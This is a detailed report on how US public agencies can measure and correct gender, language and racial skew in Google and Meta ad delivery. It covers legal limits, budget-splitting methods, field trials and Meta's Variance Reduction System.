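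Another example is recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial make-up. This matters for ads in low-income areas, which can have large minority populations. According to Pillsbury, the memo treats neutral criteria as unlawful when they are meant to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. If two agencies advertised in the same ten zip codes, only the one that picked them by race would have a problem. The safest course is to choose areas from income or eligibility figures and keep a record of the calculation.

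Courts have been more permissive than the memo. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school board's race-neutral admissions criteria, which challengers said were adopted to change a school's racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Changing the bidding objective for every user because the old one favoured men looks at least as easy to defend. The agency's written reasons for its reference distribution would still be evidence of its purpose, and a hostile reader could quote them.

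The December 2025 rule is another reason for caution about using race. The Department of Justice deleted a clause that had let recipients take "affirmative action" to overcome conditions limiting a racial group's participation, even without a finding of past discrimination. That clause had come closest, in those regulations, to permitting race-targeted outreach. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* describes a tension between the rule, which frees recipients from liability for the racial effects of neutral policies, and the July memo, which recommends that they examine those effects. An agency can satisfy both by checking the effects of its criteria and recording a race-neutral reason for each one.

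#### Advertising in other languages

In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14224 made English the official language of the United States. It revoked an order from 2000 that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to guide funding recipients in doing the same. The new order does not require federal agencies to stop offering material in other languages or bar a state from advertising in Spanish.

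Federal pressure to do so has weakened. In July 2025 the Justice Department told federal agencies to review their multilingual services and cut those that were not essential. In November 2026 the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven civil rights documents, some on pupils learning English, as reported in The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). Those documents concern schools, not advertising, but their withdrawal is another sign of weaker federal pressure.

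For food benefits, the federal Food and Nutrition Act also requires states to use bilingual staff and materials in areas where many low-income households speak a language other than English. A state running a campaign like GetCalFresh's could cite that requirement to defend its Spanish ads, which is a better answer to a critic than a general appeal to fairness.

### The EU's ban on sensitive profiling

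Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, even if the user consents. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age, language and income are not among them, so a European agency could still ask Facebook to show an ad to women, subject to equality law and Facebook's own rules.

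The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that ordinary data can count as sensitive if a sensitive trait can be inferred from them. Profiling people by the languages they use in order to reach an ethnic minority might therefore break the rule. Matching a Turkish ad to a search typed in Turkish is much safer because it requires no profile of the person. Article 26 also may not cover Google Search at all, since the Act defines search engines separately from online platforms.

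### Bans on targeting by the platforms

A platform may prohibit ad targeting that the law allows. Corpus and Koenecke note that platforms do not let US advertisers use demographic targeting for housing, employment or credit. Google's policy prohibits targeting such ads by gender, age, parental status, marital status or zip code. Meta accepted similar limits for housing ads in its 2022 settlement, according to the Department of Justice's case summary.

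These bans stop a landlord from excluding families, but they also stop a housing agency from directing extra ads to a group that received too few through the auction. Advertisers therefore have the fewest tools for correcting accidental skew where it is most likely to be unlawful. They can still change the wording, the bidding objective or the keywords, or advertise elsewhere.

In early 2025, Google let the state agency run campaigns aimed at users labelled male and female, so the agency's ads evidently fell outside the restricted categories. The agency could lose the option to target by gender if its website later promoted a loan programme. An agency should check how the platform classifies its ads before it plans around group targeting.

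The table applies to a US public agency advertising a service other than housing, jobs or credit.

| Target | Usually open to the agency | Needs legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Measuring delivery by gender; changing the bidding objective or keywords for everyone | Gender targeting or a set share for women, especially if men see fewer ads or the programme has federal money |
| Spanish speakers | Spanish ads for people who search in Spanish or use the platform in Spanish | Using language to reach Hispanic residents as an ethnic group; a fixed share of applications |
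| A racial group | Measuring delivery where data exist; adding channels that reach the whole community | Any targeting, uploaded list or budget share based on race |
| Older people | Age-targeted ads for services that older people need or qualify for | Age limits on who can see ads for a federally funded programme open to all ages |
| Low-income areas | Choosing places by income or eligibility figures | Choosing places with their racial make-up in mind |

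## Correcting delivery by splitting the budget

Where the law and the platform allow an agency to target by group, it can split one campaign into several, each aimed at one group with its own budget. Google or Meta still decides which women or Spanish speakers see the ad, but it can no longer move money between groups.

### The procedure

1. Copy the campaign once for each group, changing only the targeting.
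2. Give each copy a first budget.
3. Keep the copies from competing for the same people.
4. Wait until the learning period is over.
5. Measure each group's share of delivery, with a confidence interval.
6. Reset the budgets, and repeat from step 4 until delivery is within the agency's tolerance.

The budgets follow from what each group costs. If C_g is the CPM for group g, a budget of B_g buys 1,000 × B_g / C_g impressions. For the impressions to match the target shares t_g,

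B_g must be proportional to t_g × C_g

Suppose the target is 23% Spanish speakers, and the CPM is $80 for them and $50 for English speakers. Multiplying each group's target share by its CPM gives 0.23 × 80 = 18.4 for Spanish speakers and 0.77 × 50 = 38.5 for English speakers, so the Spanish campaign needs 18.4 / (18.4 + 38.5), or 32%, of the budget.

An agency with a target for clicks or conversions bases the split on the cost of each one instead. In *Using Facebook Advertising to Recruit Representative Samples*, a Canadian study, clicks from men cost Can$1.16 each and clicks from women cost Can$0.64. At those prices, an agency that wanted equal numbers of clicks from men and women would spend 64% of its budget on men.

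Prices from the old, unsplit campaign can be a poor guide to splitting the budget. In the state agency's original click campaign, women's impressions cost about 5% less than men's, so the rule would have given women slightly under half of the money. But when the agency aimed campaigns at women alone, their impressions cost more than men's. A campaign open to everyone can reach women through only the cheapest auctions. It is safer to start with budgets equal to the target shares, as the state agency did, and adjust them once the new campaigns have their own prices.

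Google also lets advertisers bid more for one demographic group while showing the ad to everyone, which would be simpler than splitting the budget. But the Maximise conversions bidding strategy does not apply most of these adjustments, so an agency that uses it needs separate campaigns.

### Keeping the campaigns apart

Two copies of a campaign could bid against each other and raise the price. According to Google, only one of the keywords in an account that match the same search can enter the auction, so they do not compete. The risk is therefore greater if a vendor runs the copies from separate accounts.

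Even within one account, overlap also means the agency cannot control which budget pays for a user who fits two campaigns. Google chooses between the campaigns partly by relevance and Ad Rank, and it may not consider one that is short of money. On Facebook, Ali and colleagues found similar skews whether or not their own ads could compete with each other, so overlap may harm budgets more than measurements.

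Unknown users, whom Google has not labelled male or female, are the main source of overlap in a split by gender. Corpus and Koenecke report that Google does not let advertisers target them alone, so an advertiser can only reach them along with one gender, by excluding the other. If it ran one campaign for men and unknown users and another for women and unknown users, every unknown user would be eligible for both.

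Corpus and Koenecke avoided this by alternating between two pairs of campaigns:

| Cycle | One campaign | The other campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A | Women only | Men and unknown users |
| B | Men only | Women and unknown users |

In each cycle, every user fits exactly one campaign. Users of unknown gender share a budget with men in one cycle and with women in the other. The researchers varied the days and times of each cycle so that neither got all the weekends or all the evenings.

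### Waiting out the learning period

Splitting a campaign slows learning, because each part gets only some of the conversions. The state agency's $65 a day would buy 26 conversions at its target cost. Four campaigns that each ran half the time would average 6.5 conversions a day, and each could need about eight days to collect 50, Google's rough upper limit for learning. For an agency with two applications a day, the same design could take 100 days. That agency would do better to use two campaigns or a bidding objective that counts a more frequent event.

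Google lists reactivating a bid strategy as one reason the "Learning" status appears, so an agency that alternates between campaigns by pausing and restarting them should check whether the status returns at each switch.

### The state agency's trial

The agency ran the split for six weeks in January and February 2025. Corpus and Koenecke applied the two-cycle design to both the click campaign and the conversion campaign, splitting each budget equally between men and women. The table gives the male share of impressions among labelled users, where 0.5 is parity. "Single-gender" campaigns were open only to men or only to women, and "mixed" campaigns were open to one gender and users of unknown gender.

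| Objective | Version | Male share | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Original | 0.550 | 0.548 to 0.554 |
| Clicks | Single-gender | 0.522 | 0.510 to 0.534 |
| Clicks | Mixed | 0.547 | 0.533 to 0.561 |
| Conversions | Original | 0.486 | 0.480 to 0.491 |
| Conversions | Single-gender | 0.526 | 0.508 to 0.543 |
| Conversions | Mixed | 0.494 | 0.478 to 0.511 |

For clicks, the single-gender campaigns closed 2.8 points of the 5-point gap, far more than chance would explain. For conversions, they over-corrected, turning a 1.4-point lean towards women into a 2.6-point lean towards men.

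Both mixed versions ended up close to the original campaigns, probably because the agency set each mixed campaign's budget but not the share spent on unknown users. Men accounted for 53.2% of the mixed click campaigns' spending on labelled users. If the two campaigns spent equal amounts, and 70% of the men's budget went to labelled men, then only about 62% of the women's budget went to labelled women. Google spent the rest on unknown users, whose clicks were presumably cheaper than those of the remaining women.

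Including unknown users therefore gives the bidding system back some control over delivery. Delivery moved back towards men when the objective was clicks and towards women when it was conversions. This shift is one of the trial's firmer findings, because the single-gender and mixed campaigns ran in the same weeks and the differences between them (2.5 points for clicks and 3.2 for conversions) are larger than their margins of error.

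CPM rose as the targeting narrowed, from the original campaigns to the mixed ones to the single-gender ones. This is what one would expect, because a narrower audience offers fewer cheap auctions. *How to improve representativeness and cost-effectiveness in samples recruited through meta* (Neundorf and Öztürk, 2023) describes a similar trade-off between cost and representativeness in survey recruitment in four countries.

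In the single-gender campaigns, impressions shown to women cost more than those shown to men under both objectives. The gap was smaller in the mixed campaigns. When the objective was clicks, the published shares of spending and impressions imply that impressions shown to women cost about 10% more in the single-gender campaigns and 6% more in the mixed ones.

The trial has several weaknesses:

- It lasted six weeks, against 31 for the original campaigns, because money was short. The published shares cover the whole six weeks, so they include the learning period.
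- It ran in winter, while the original campaigns ran from April to November. The website covers taxes, and the people who search for tax help in January may differ from those who search in July. No original campaign ran alongside the trial to show what the season alone would have done.
- Nobody ran a plain two-way split. Corpus and Koenecke approximated one by adding together the men-only and women-only campaigns, which never ran at the same time.

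### Whether the mixed campaigns reduced the skew

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that the split that includes unknown users reduces skew and is a useful middle ground between the original campaign and a split that excludes them. The click figures do not support the claim about skew. The male share fell from 0.550 to 0.547, or 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a 1.7-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. Scaled up to the original campaign, the researchers' estimated gain is about 400 more women over 31 weeks, or 13 a week. Confirming a change that small would require running the same campaigns for more than two years.

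The researchers also say the design achieved parity in spending, because the interval for the male share of spending, 0.495 to 0.568, includes 0.5. But the interval also includes 0.563, the figure for the original campaign, so the result is compatible with both full success and no effect. Their simulations of unknown users' gender do not resolve this, because they start from the same counts of labelled impressions and so have the same sampling error.

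For conversions, the mixed campaigns moved the share from 0.486 to 0.494, which is the right direction but again within the margin of error.

The mixed design still has advantages, since it kept unknown users in the audience and cost less than single-gender targeting. It was also tried with only one set of budgets, an equal split, which was unlikely to be the best one.

### Resetting the budgets

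Men accounted for 49.9% of spending in the single-gender click campaigns but 52.2% of impressions. The ratio of women's CPM to men's was therefore

(0.501 / 0.478) / (0.499 / 0.522) = 1.10

so women's impressions cost about 10% more. With equal target shares, the rule gives women

1.10 / (1.10 + 1) = 52.3% of the budget

A budget of $65 a day would be split into $34 for ads shown to women and $31 for ads shown to men. Based on the confidence interval for the impressions, the right share for women is between about 51% and 53.5% of the budget, if ad prices stay the same.

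Prices may rise as the women's campaign gets more budget, because it would have to buy more expensive auctions. In a model where price rises in proportion to impressions, a 10% gap in CPM at equal budgets means that women's prices climb about 20% faster, and parity would require giving the women's campaign 54.6% of the budget. Giving it 52.3% would lower the male share only to about 51.1%, and the next reset would lower it to 50.6%, since each reset closes half of the remaining gap. With six weeks of data, the margin of error was 1.2 points, so an agency of this size could not distinguish the later resets from chance and might as well stop after one or two.

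For a mixed campaign, the agency should calculate the cost in the formula by dividing everything the campaign spent, including the money that went to unknown users, by the impressions it delivered to the labelled group. If the two mixed click campaigns spent equal amounts, labelled men received 0.547 / 0.453, or 1.21, impressions for every one that labelled women received. Parity would then require giving about 54.7% of the budget to the campaign aimed at women and unknown users. Corpus and Koenecke recommend updating budgets in this way but report no results from a second round, so a second round is the obvious next test.

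The agency could also have balanced its delivery without targeting anyone by gender. Its click campaign leaned towards men and its conversion campaign slightly towards women, so delivery would have been even if 22% of labelled impressions had come from the click campaign and 78% from the conversion campaign. But the widths of the published intervals suggest that the conversion campaign delivered little more than a third as many impressions as the click campaign, so moving money into it might have raised women's share while showing the ad to fewer women.

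### Recruiting voters in North Carolina

Splitting the budget works only if each campaign reaches its target group. Gelauff and colleagues learned this from their campaigns that used about $18,000 of Facebook ads to recruit voters in Durham and Greensboro. They define a campaign's "specificity" as the share of its recruits who belonged to its target group.

| How they chose the audience | City | Group's share of population | Specificity | 95% interval |
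|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in African American culture | Durham | 37% | 21% | 16–27% |
| Interest in Hispanic culture | Durham | 14% | 12% | 5–22% |
| No college experience | Durham | 13% | 12% | 6–20% |
| Users resembling listed Black voters | Durham | 37% | 21% | 8–39% |
| List of Black voters | Durham | 37% | 69% | 57–79% |
| List of Black voters | Greensboro | 41% | 70% | 60–81% |

The overall share of Black recruits is a weighted average of the campaigns' specificities, so if every campaign's specificity is below 37%, no division of the budget can bring the overall share up to 37%. Even if all the money had gone to the campaign for people interested in African American culture, only 21% of recruits would have been Black.

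That campaign also recruited fewer Black voters per dollar than the campaign open to everyone, even though it was meant to help them. The evidence against the Hispanic and education categories is weaker, because their intervals include the population share. But a category that only matches the population share cannot correct a shortfall elsewhere.

The failed categories relied on Facebook's guesses about interests and background. Asking Facebook to find people who resembled those on a list worked no better. In Greensboro, the researchers gave it one list of men and another of women. Men accounted for 56% of the spending when Facebook worked from the list of men and 54% when it worked from the list of women. The voter lists worked better because the state had already recorded each person's race and age, so Facebook only had to match names to accounts.

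Some inferred labels avoid this problem. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) describes a survey in seven European countries and the United States in which about 86% to 93% of answers matched Facebook's labels for sex, age and region. A split by gender or age is therefore more promising than one by inferred race or education.

Voter lists leave out unregistered residents, including noncitizens. Gelauff and colleagues ran an extra campaign for people not on their lists, but found that it undid much of the balance.

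#### Choosing how many campaigns to run

Balancing some traits can unbalance others. The Greensboro lists by race and age were 54% to 61% female, but women cast 49% to 86% of the votes each campaign brought in. An agency that wants to balance race, age and gender together has to plan for every combination, so the number of campaigns grows quickly.

Small campaigns seem to cost more per click. The researchers ran one campaign for Black voters in Greensboro at about $100 a day, then randomly divided the list into four campaigns at $25 a day each. The average cost per click rose and varied more. When they went back to the single campaign, it performed much as before, so the audience had not simply tired of the ad.

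Gelauff and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that decides which groups should share a campaign and how much money each campaign should get. For each group i, it needs three numbers:

- α_i is the group's target share
- φ_i is the number of conversions a dollar buys from the group
- q_i is the group's weight in a shared campaign, which determines how much of the money it attracts

A campaign with budget b then brings in this many conversions from group i:

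b × φ_i × q_i / (sum of q over the groups in the campaign)

To reach its target, each group needs a minimum level of spending, relative to the campaign's total weight, that is proportional to α_i / (φ_i × q_i). The algorithm sorts the groups by this minimum, puts groups with similar minimums in the same campaign, and gives each campaign enough money for the group with the highest minimum. It can leave out a group that would cost too much. If every group has its own campaign, the algorithm gives the simple budget rule of target share times cost per conversion.

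Suppose three groups of equal size cost $5, $6 and $20 per conversion, and the agency can run only two campaigns. The first two groups share one campaign, with $6 spent on each group, and the third group gets its own campaign with $20. The groups then produce 1.2, 1 and 1 conversions, so the last two each make up 31% of the total, or 94% of their one-third target. An agency may accept that shortfall, and the algorithm lets it choose what share of the target counts as success, such as 90%.

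In a simulation with Greensboro data and 12 groups defined by race, age and gender, four campaigns brought every group to at least 70% of its target at $25.09 per vote. Aiming for the full target raised the cost to $34.02 per vote, and one group still fell short. With only two campaigns, aiming for the full target cost $43.67 per vote, and three groups fell short.

These prices are rough. The simulation held each group's conversion rate fixed, so it ignored the extra cost the researchers had measured in small campaigns. They also assumed that Facebook would divide a shared budget in proportion to the size of each group's voter list, but in their own campaigns groups received between about 0.4 and 1.6 times their proportional share. A city could start from the algorithm's plan but should expect to recalculate it as votes come in, as Gelauff and colleagues suggest.

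### Signs that a split is failing

In the state agency's single-gender click campaigns, women's share of labelled impressions rose from 45.0% to 47.8%. If average CPM also rose by 6%, the same spending on labelled users would buy about as many impressions among women as before, and if it rose by more, it would buy fewer. Corpus and Koenecke call the increase in cost substantial, so the agency may have reached women fewer times for the same money. An agency should track women's impressions per dollar as well as their share.

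Spending more on a group also achieves little if the ad does not interest its members. *Advertising Online Surveys on Social Media* reports that ads with a political theme recruited too many men and too many highly educated people, and that extra versions aimed only at women or at less educated people did not solve the problem. In that case, the agency should change the ad before it changes the budget again.

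*Missing unknown users.* The single-gender campaigns reached no users whose gender was unknown. The skew figure leaves these users out, so it can improve even as they stop seeing the ad. Google's *Exclude demographic segments* warns that excluding the "Unknown" segment could keep a substantial number of people from seeing an ad. If these users' share of impressions drops sharply after a split, the agency should add mixed campaigns or reach them some other way.

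Imana and colleagues, who tested equal budgets for four groups on Meta, caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. In the state agency's click campaigns, men received 52.2% of the impressions even though the money was split almost exactly evenly. A vendor's report that it spent the same on women and men is therefore not enough to show that delivery was equal.

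## Corrections made inside the platform

An agency that splits its budget corrects delivery from outside the platform, by reading reports and resetting budgets every few weeks. A platform can correct delivery inside the auction, one user at a time. It can do this for every advertiser, including those that never check who saw their ads and those, such as landlords, that it bars from targeting by group.

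In exchange, the agency lets the platform decide which groups to compare, which reference distribution to use, how large a gap to tolerate and who bears the cost. The best-documented example is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which the company built for housing ads under its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department.

### How Meta adjusts the bids

Meta's engineers explain the system in Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It works as a loop:

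1. Meta calculates the eligible ratio described earlier, which serves as the reference distribution.
2. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta counts its impressions by gender and estimated race. It counts in batches and adds random noise to protect individual users' privacy.
3. Meta compares the counts with the reference to see which groups have received too few impressions.
4. The next time the ad enters an auction, a machine-learning model receives the direction of each group's gap and a numerical summary of the user's past activity. Meta does not tell the model the user's gender or race.
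5. The model predicts whether showing the ad to this user would narrow the gap, and Meta multiplies the bid accordingly.
6. Meta updates the counts and repeats the process until the ad stops running.

The model can work without knowing anyone's gender or race only because people's activity on Meta's apps partly reveals both.

The multiplier applies to the bid part of the auction formula, not to the quality score. In the earlier example, an agency's ad was worth 0.45 for one user and 0.25 for another, and a rival ad was worth 0.30 for each. The quality score contributed 0.05 to each of the agency's figures. If the second user belongs to an under-served group, a multiplier of 1.3 raises the agency ad's value to 0.20 × 1.3 + 0.05, or 0.31, which is enough to beat the rival. A multiplier of 0.6 for the first user lowers the value to 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.05, or 0.29, so the rival ad wins that auction.

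Meta uses one fixed multiplier for all increases, large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. In the version that also lowers bids, the reduction pushes the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. Separate models handle gender and race, and the bid rises only if both output an increase. If an ad has reached too few women but too many Black users, the two models will tend to give opposite results for a Black woman, and the bid to show her the ad will not rise.

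According to Meta (2023), the system tries to close the gap "no matter the cause of that variance". An agency therefore does not have to work out whether the gap comes from competition, response rates or predicted relevance, but it also learns nothing about the cause.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the system on live ads for two weeks. They counted the ads whose delivery was more than 10% away from the reference, using the variance measure described earlier, and report how far that number fell:

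| Version | Gender | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

If 40 of every 100 ads had been outside the limit for race, the stronger version would have left about 18 outside it. The improvement took about two weeks to level off, so a short campaign may benefit less.

### The settlement's targets

Meta did not have to bring every ad within the limit. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out how the share of housing ads that had to comply would rise to the final targets given earlier. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the stages were:

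| Trait and limit | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

These targets give every ad equal weight, whether it has a million impressions or just over a thousand. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using nearly 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta in 2024. The final target for race lets 19% of ads miss the 10% limit. If those were the ads with the most impressions, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were a random selection.

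Nobody has shown that Meta favoured small ads in this way, though the targets would have allowed it, and housing ads may differ from political ones. The researchers suggest setting a separate target for each size of campaign.

### What has happened since June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then. Public updates had become scarce well before that date. The Department of Justice case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, the last of which confirmed that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024. A second Justice Department page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, was still dated January 2025 a year later.

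Meta's announcement of the system was still online in August 2026, but that is weak evidence that the software is still running. The last dated update in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), written by Meta's head of civil rights at the time, is from December 2023.

Meta's limits on targeting seem to have outlasted the settlement. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, still bars advertisers from choosing a gender or zip code for housing, job and financial ads. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, found that between 28 June and 1 August Meta altered only two of the 39 sentences on its help page about these categories. Those rules restrict what advertisers can choose, so they could stay in force even if Meta had stopped correcting delivery.

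Legal pressure on Meta has eased but not ended. The Justice Department had accused the company of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and federal agencies have since largely abandoned the disparate impact theory but not the other. A housing authority that advertises on Meta should check its own delivery reports instead of assuming that the system is running.

### Whether an agency can opt in

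Advertisers cannot turn the system on or off separately. While it was known to be running, it applied when an advertiser declared an ad to be about housing, employment or credit. Meta launched it for US housing ads in January 2023 and, according to Austin, had extended it to employment and credit ads by October. A public body advertising a flat, a vacancy or a loan must declare the category regardless of the system.

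An agency advertising food benefits or tax advice has no proper way to turn on the system. Imana and colleagues turned it on for ads about golf and hair products by declaring them as housing ads, and they knew of no case in which Meta had rejected an ad for this. But Meta warns that it may pause ads with the wrong category. The agency would also lose most of its other tools. It could no longer target by gender or age, exclude places, select an area with a radius under 15 miles, or set its own bid multipliers.

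Even an agency that qualifies cannot choose the reference. It can change the eligible audience through its targeting, but it cannot enter a figure such as 50% women. GetCalFresh could not have used the system to pursue its 23% target, because the system covers gender and estimated race but not language.

Timmaraju and colleagues defend using the eligible audience as the reference on the grounds that it does not depend on the ranking algorithm and still reflects what the advertiser wants. They accept that a reference could instead come from a population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. The bidding loop does not seem to require Meta's choice, so a platform could let agencies supply a census figure.

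Writing for the non-profit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the goal should not depend on past ad delivery at all. The eligible ratio does depend on it, because a group that has recently received fewer ads gets a lower reference.

### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on live ads. They used six ads: two for universities and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and a financial product. They ran each ad twice, once declared as housing and once not, for 24 hours with a budget of $20 per copy. Each copy went to its own audience of about 30,000 people from the balanced North Carolina voter lists described earlier. They tested every ad for both race and gender, with three pairs of audiences each time, for a total of 36 pairs.

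Without the system, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender gap needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system.

These figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers estimated the reference from the corrected ads themselves. The raw shares for the hair-product ad are stronger evidence that the system changed who saw it:

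| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of users reached who were Black |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Estimated reference | 42% |

The correction was much weaker when the same ad was declared as employment or credit, and the gap stayed above 10%. The settlement set targets only for housing, so Meta was free to apply a looser standard elsewhere. This comparison used a single ad, and other ads might have produced different results. Still, a public employer has good reason not to assume that its job ads received the same correction as housing ads.

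The system also made advertising more expensive. On average, an ad reached 9.82% fewer people with the system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. A campaign that would have reached 10,000 people would reach about 9,000 for the same money. Meta does not report the multiplier or its effect on price, so an agency would see somewhat weaker results without seeing the cause.

These averages come from very small, one-day campaigns in one state. The system took a few hours to take effect, so part of each corrected campaign ran uncorrected, and a longer campaign could lose more or less reach. The two copies in each pair also faced different rival advertisers because they went to different audiences. That adds noise to any single pair but is unlikely to explain a loss averaged over 36 pairs.

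### Levelling down

The settlement's test also lets a platform close a gap by showing an ad less to the better-served group, without showing it more to anyone else. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, and the reference is 50/50. Cutting men's impressions to 400 would reduce the gap from 10% to zero and pass the test, but women would still get only 400 impressions.

In the auction example, lowering the bid for the first user without raising it for the second makes the ad lose both auctions. The two users are then equal because neither sees the ad.

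Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs of hair-product ads. In four pairs, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal of exposure and the other did not gain as much. Levelling down therefore happened while the system was meeting its official measure of success, though six small pairs for one ad cannot show how common it is.

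In Meta's own results, the version that could also lower bids did much better on the company's measure, which counts only how many ads fall outside the limit, not how many people see them. With the published settings, lowering a bid is also more likely to push an ad to the bottom than raising one is to lift it to the top. A platform that tunes its software to this measure therefore has a reason to take impressions away.

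The researchers recommend a rule that total impressions must not fall, the same safeguard that worked in Baumann and colleagues' simulation. It would stop the platform from closing gaps by showing fewer ads, but someone would still have to pay for the more expensive impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it prices these ads. Ebadolahi, whose standards draw on their analysis, wants platforms to at least tell advertisers what compliance costs them.

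### Meta's system against an equal budget split

To find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with a simple budget split. They gave $5 each to separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and $20 to a single campaign with Meta's system on. They repeated this 36 times with the same six ads.

In the vast majority of comparisons, the split reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men for the same total budget, so Meta's system could have served all these groups better without more spending.

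A likely reason is that the system's fixed multiplier raises the bid by the same proportion however large a correction the ad needs, so the ad can win expensive impressions it did not need. In a split, ordinary bidding can select the cheapest impressions within each group. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Splitting a budget can still raise costs. The result came from a comparison with Meta's correction, not with an uncorrected campaign, and the state agency paid more per impression when it split its campaigns by gender. Few agencies could copy the design, because the researchers had voter records that stated each person's race, and a public agency that divided its budget by race would face the legal problems described earlier.

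Meta could split an advertiser's budget itself, using the race estimates it already makes. Imana and colleagues point out that the company already sells tools that divide budgets automatically. An agency could check a split more easily than a hidden multiplier, because it could see how much money went to each group.

### Counting some conversions for more

An agency can also change what it asks the platform to maximise, without changing the auction itself. Google lets advertisers give each conversion a value and bid for the highest total value instead of the most conversions. If an agency gives applications from an under-reached group a higher value than others, it is asking Google to pay more for them.

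One way to do this is with a value rule. According to Google's *Conversion value rules*, a rule can add to, multiply or replace a conversion's value based on the user's audience, location, device or travel itinerary. Audiences include lists of known customers and what Google calls "detailed demographics". Gender, age and language are not separate conditions, so an agency should not plan on weighting by them unless its account offers the option. Only one rule can apply to each conversion, so two weights cannot be combined.

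Location is probably the most useful condition for a public agency. The agency could give double weight to applications from counties where few eligible people had enrolled, and could justify this with enrolment figures without referring to anyone's race or sex.

An advertiser that knows more about its applicants may be able to set the value itself in its tagging code, the code on a website that reports conversions. Google's *About conversion value rules* promotes the rules as a way to adjust values "without having to change tagging code". GetCalFresh's form asked for a preferred language, so the service could in principle have reported a higher value for each application in Spanish. The state agency could not do this for gender, because a second click on its website did not reveal whether the visitor was a man or a woman.

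#### Choosing the weight

In the earlier model of rising prices, multiplying the value of one group's conversions by w multiplies the ratio of that group's conversions to everyone else's by w. To move the group from a share s to a target t, the agency needs

w = [t / (1 − t)] / [s / (1 − s)]

For GetCalFresh, moving from 7% to 23% would require counting each application from a Spanish speaker as about four applications, which is the ratio of the two odds (0.299 / 0.075).

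The outcome depends heavily on the model. Koenecke and colleagues' straight-line estimate implied that 2.9 fewer English speakers would apply for each extra Spanish speaker. At that rate, any weight above 2.9 would move the whole budget to Spanish ads, and about 65% of applicants would speak Spanish. If the rate were six to one instead, a weight of four would move none of the budget. The real response probably lies between these extremes, so an agency would have to start with a small weight and raise it in steps.

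A weight also behaves differently from a fixed share when prices change. Suppose GetCalFresh had found that a weight of four produced 23%, and the price of reaching Spanish speakers then began to climb twice as fast. In the rising-price model, their share would fall to about 13%. With a fixed share of 23%, the service would keep the share but get fewer applications in total. Unlike a weight, a fixed share doesn't limit how many other applicants the agency gives up for each extra one from the group.

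That makes a weight a reasonable choice for an agency that cares about parity and has a strict limit on cost, but a poor one for an agency that has promised a particular distribution. A weight may also be harder to defend in public, because counting one applicant as four draws attention to a trade-off that most people in the GetCalFresh survey disliked. They preferred recruiting several English speakers to recruiting one Spanish speaker, yet many people in the survey accepted budget splits that implied the opposite.

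A weight works only if Google can predict which searchers belong to the group. Language should be fairly easy to predict, since the search terms and the user's settings reveal it. If Google cannot tell the groups apart before the click, it will raise or lower its bids for everyone. The agency should also keep an unweighted count of applications, because total value can rise while the number of people helped falls.

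### Research on fairer auctions

Researchers have proposed changes to the auction and to the bids that enter it. According to a review by Imana and colleagues, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) would have the platform run the auction under a constraint that balances each ad's exposure across groups. Nasr and Tschantz would leave the auction as it is and change the advertisers' bids, which is closer to what Meta did. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2022) work with individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment, so their approach does not set group shares. Other work looks for ways to accommodate advertisers that want a diverse audience without harming the rest. Dwork and Ilvento (2019) warn that a system can be unfair as a whole even if each part is fair, which applies to all of these proposals. An agency cannot adopt most of them on its own because it does not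 run the auction. In principle, it could use a bidding strategy of the kind Nasr and Tschantz propose, but an advertiser that lets Google or Meta set its bids no longer has the control this requires.

### Fully automated campaigns

Platforms now offer campaign types that automate much more than the bid. Google's Performance Max chooses where to show ads across the company's services, and Meta's Advantage+ tools configure much of a campaign for the advertiser. This automation leaves an agency with fewer settings for correcting a skew.

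Value weights are one setting that remains available in Performance Max. Google's *Set up conversion value rules* lists it among the campaign types that support the rules, along with Search, Shopping and Display. An agency can therefore still tell Google that applications from certain places or from people on a certain list are worth more, but it cannot use the rules to guarantee a share.

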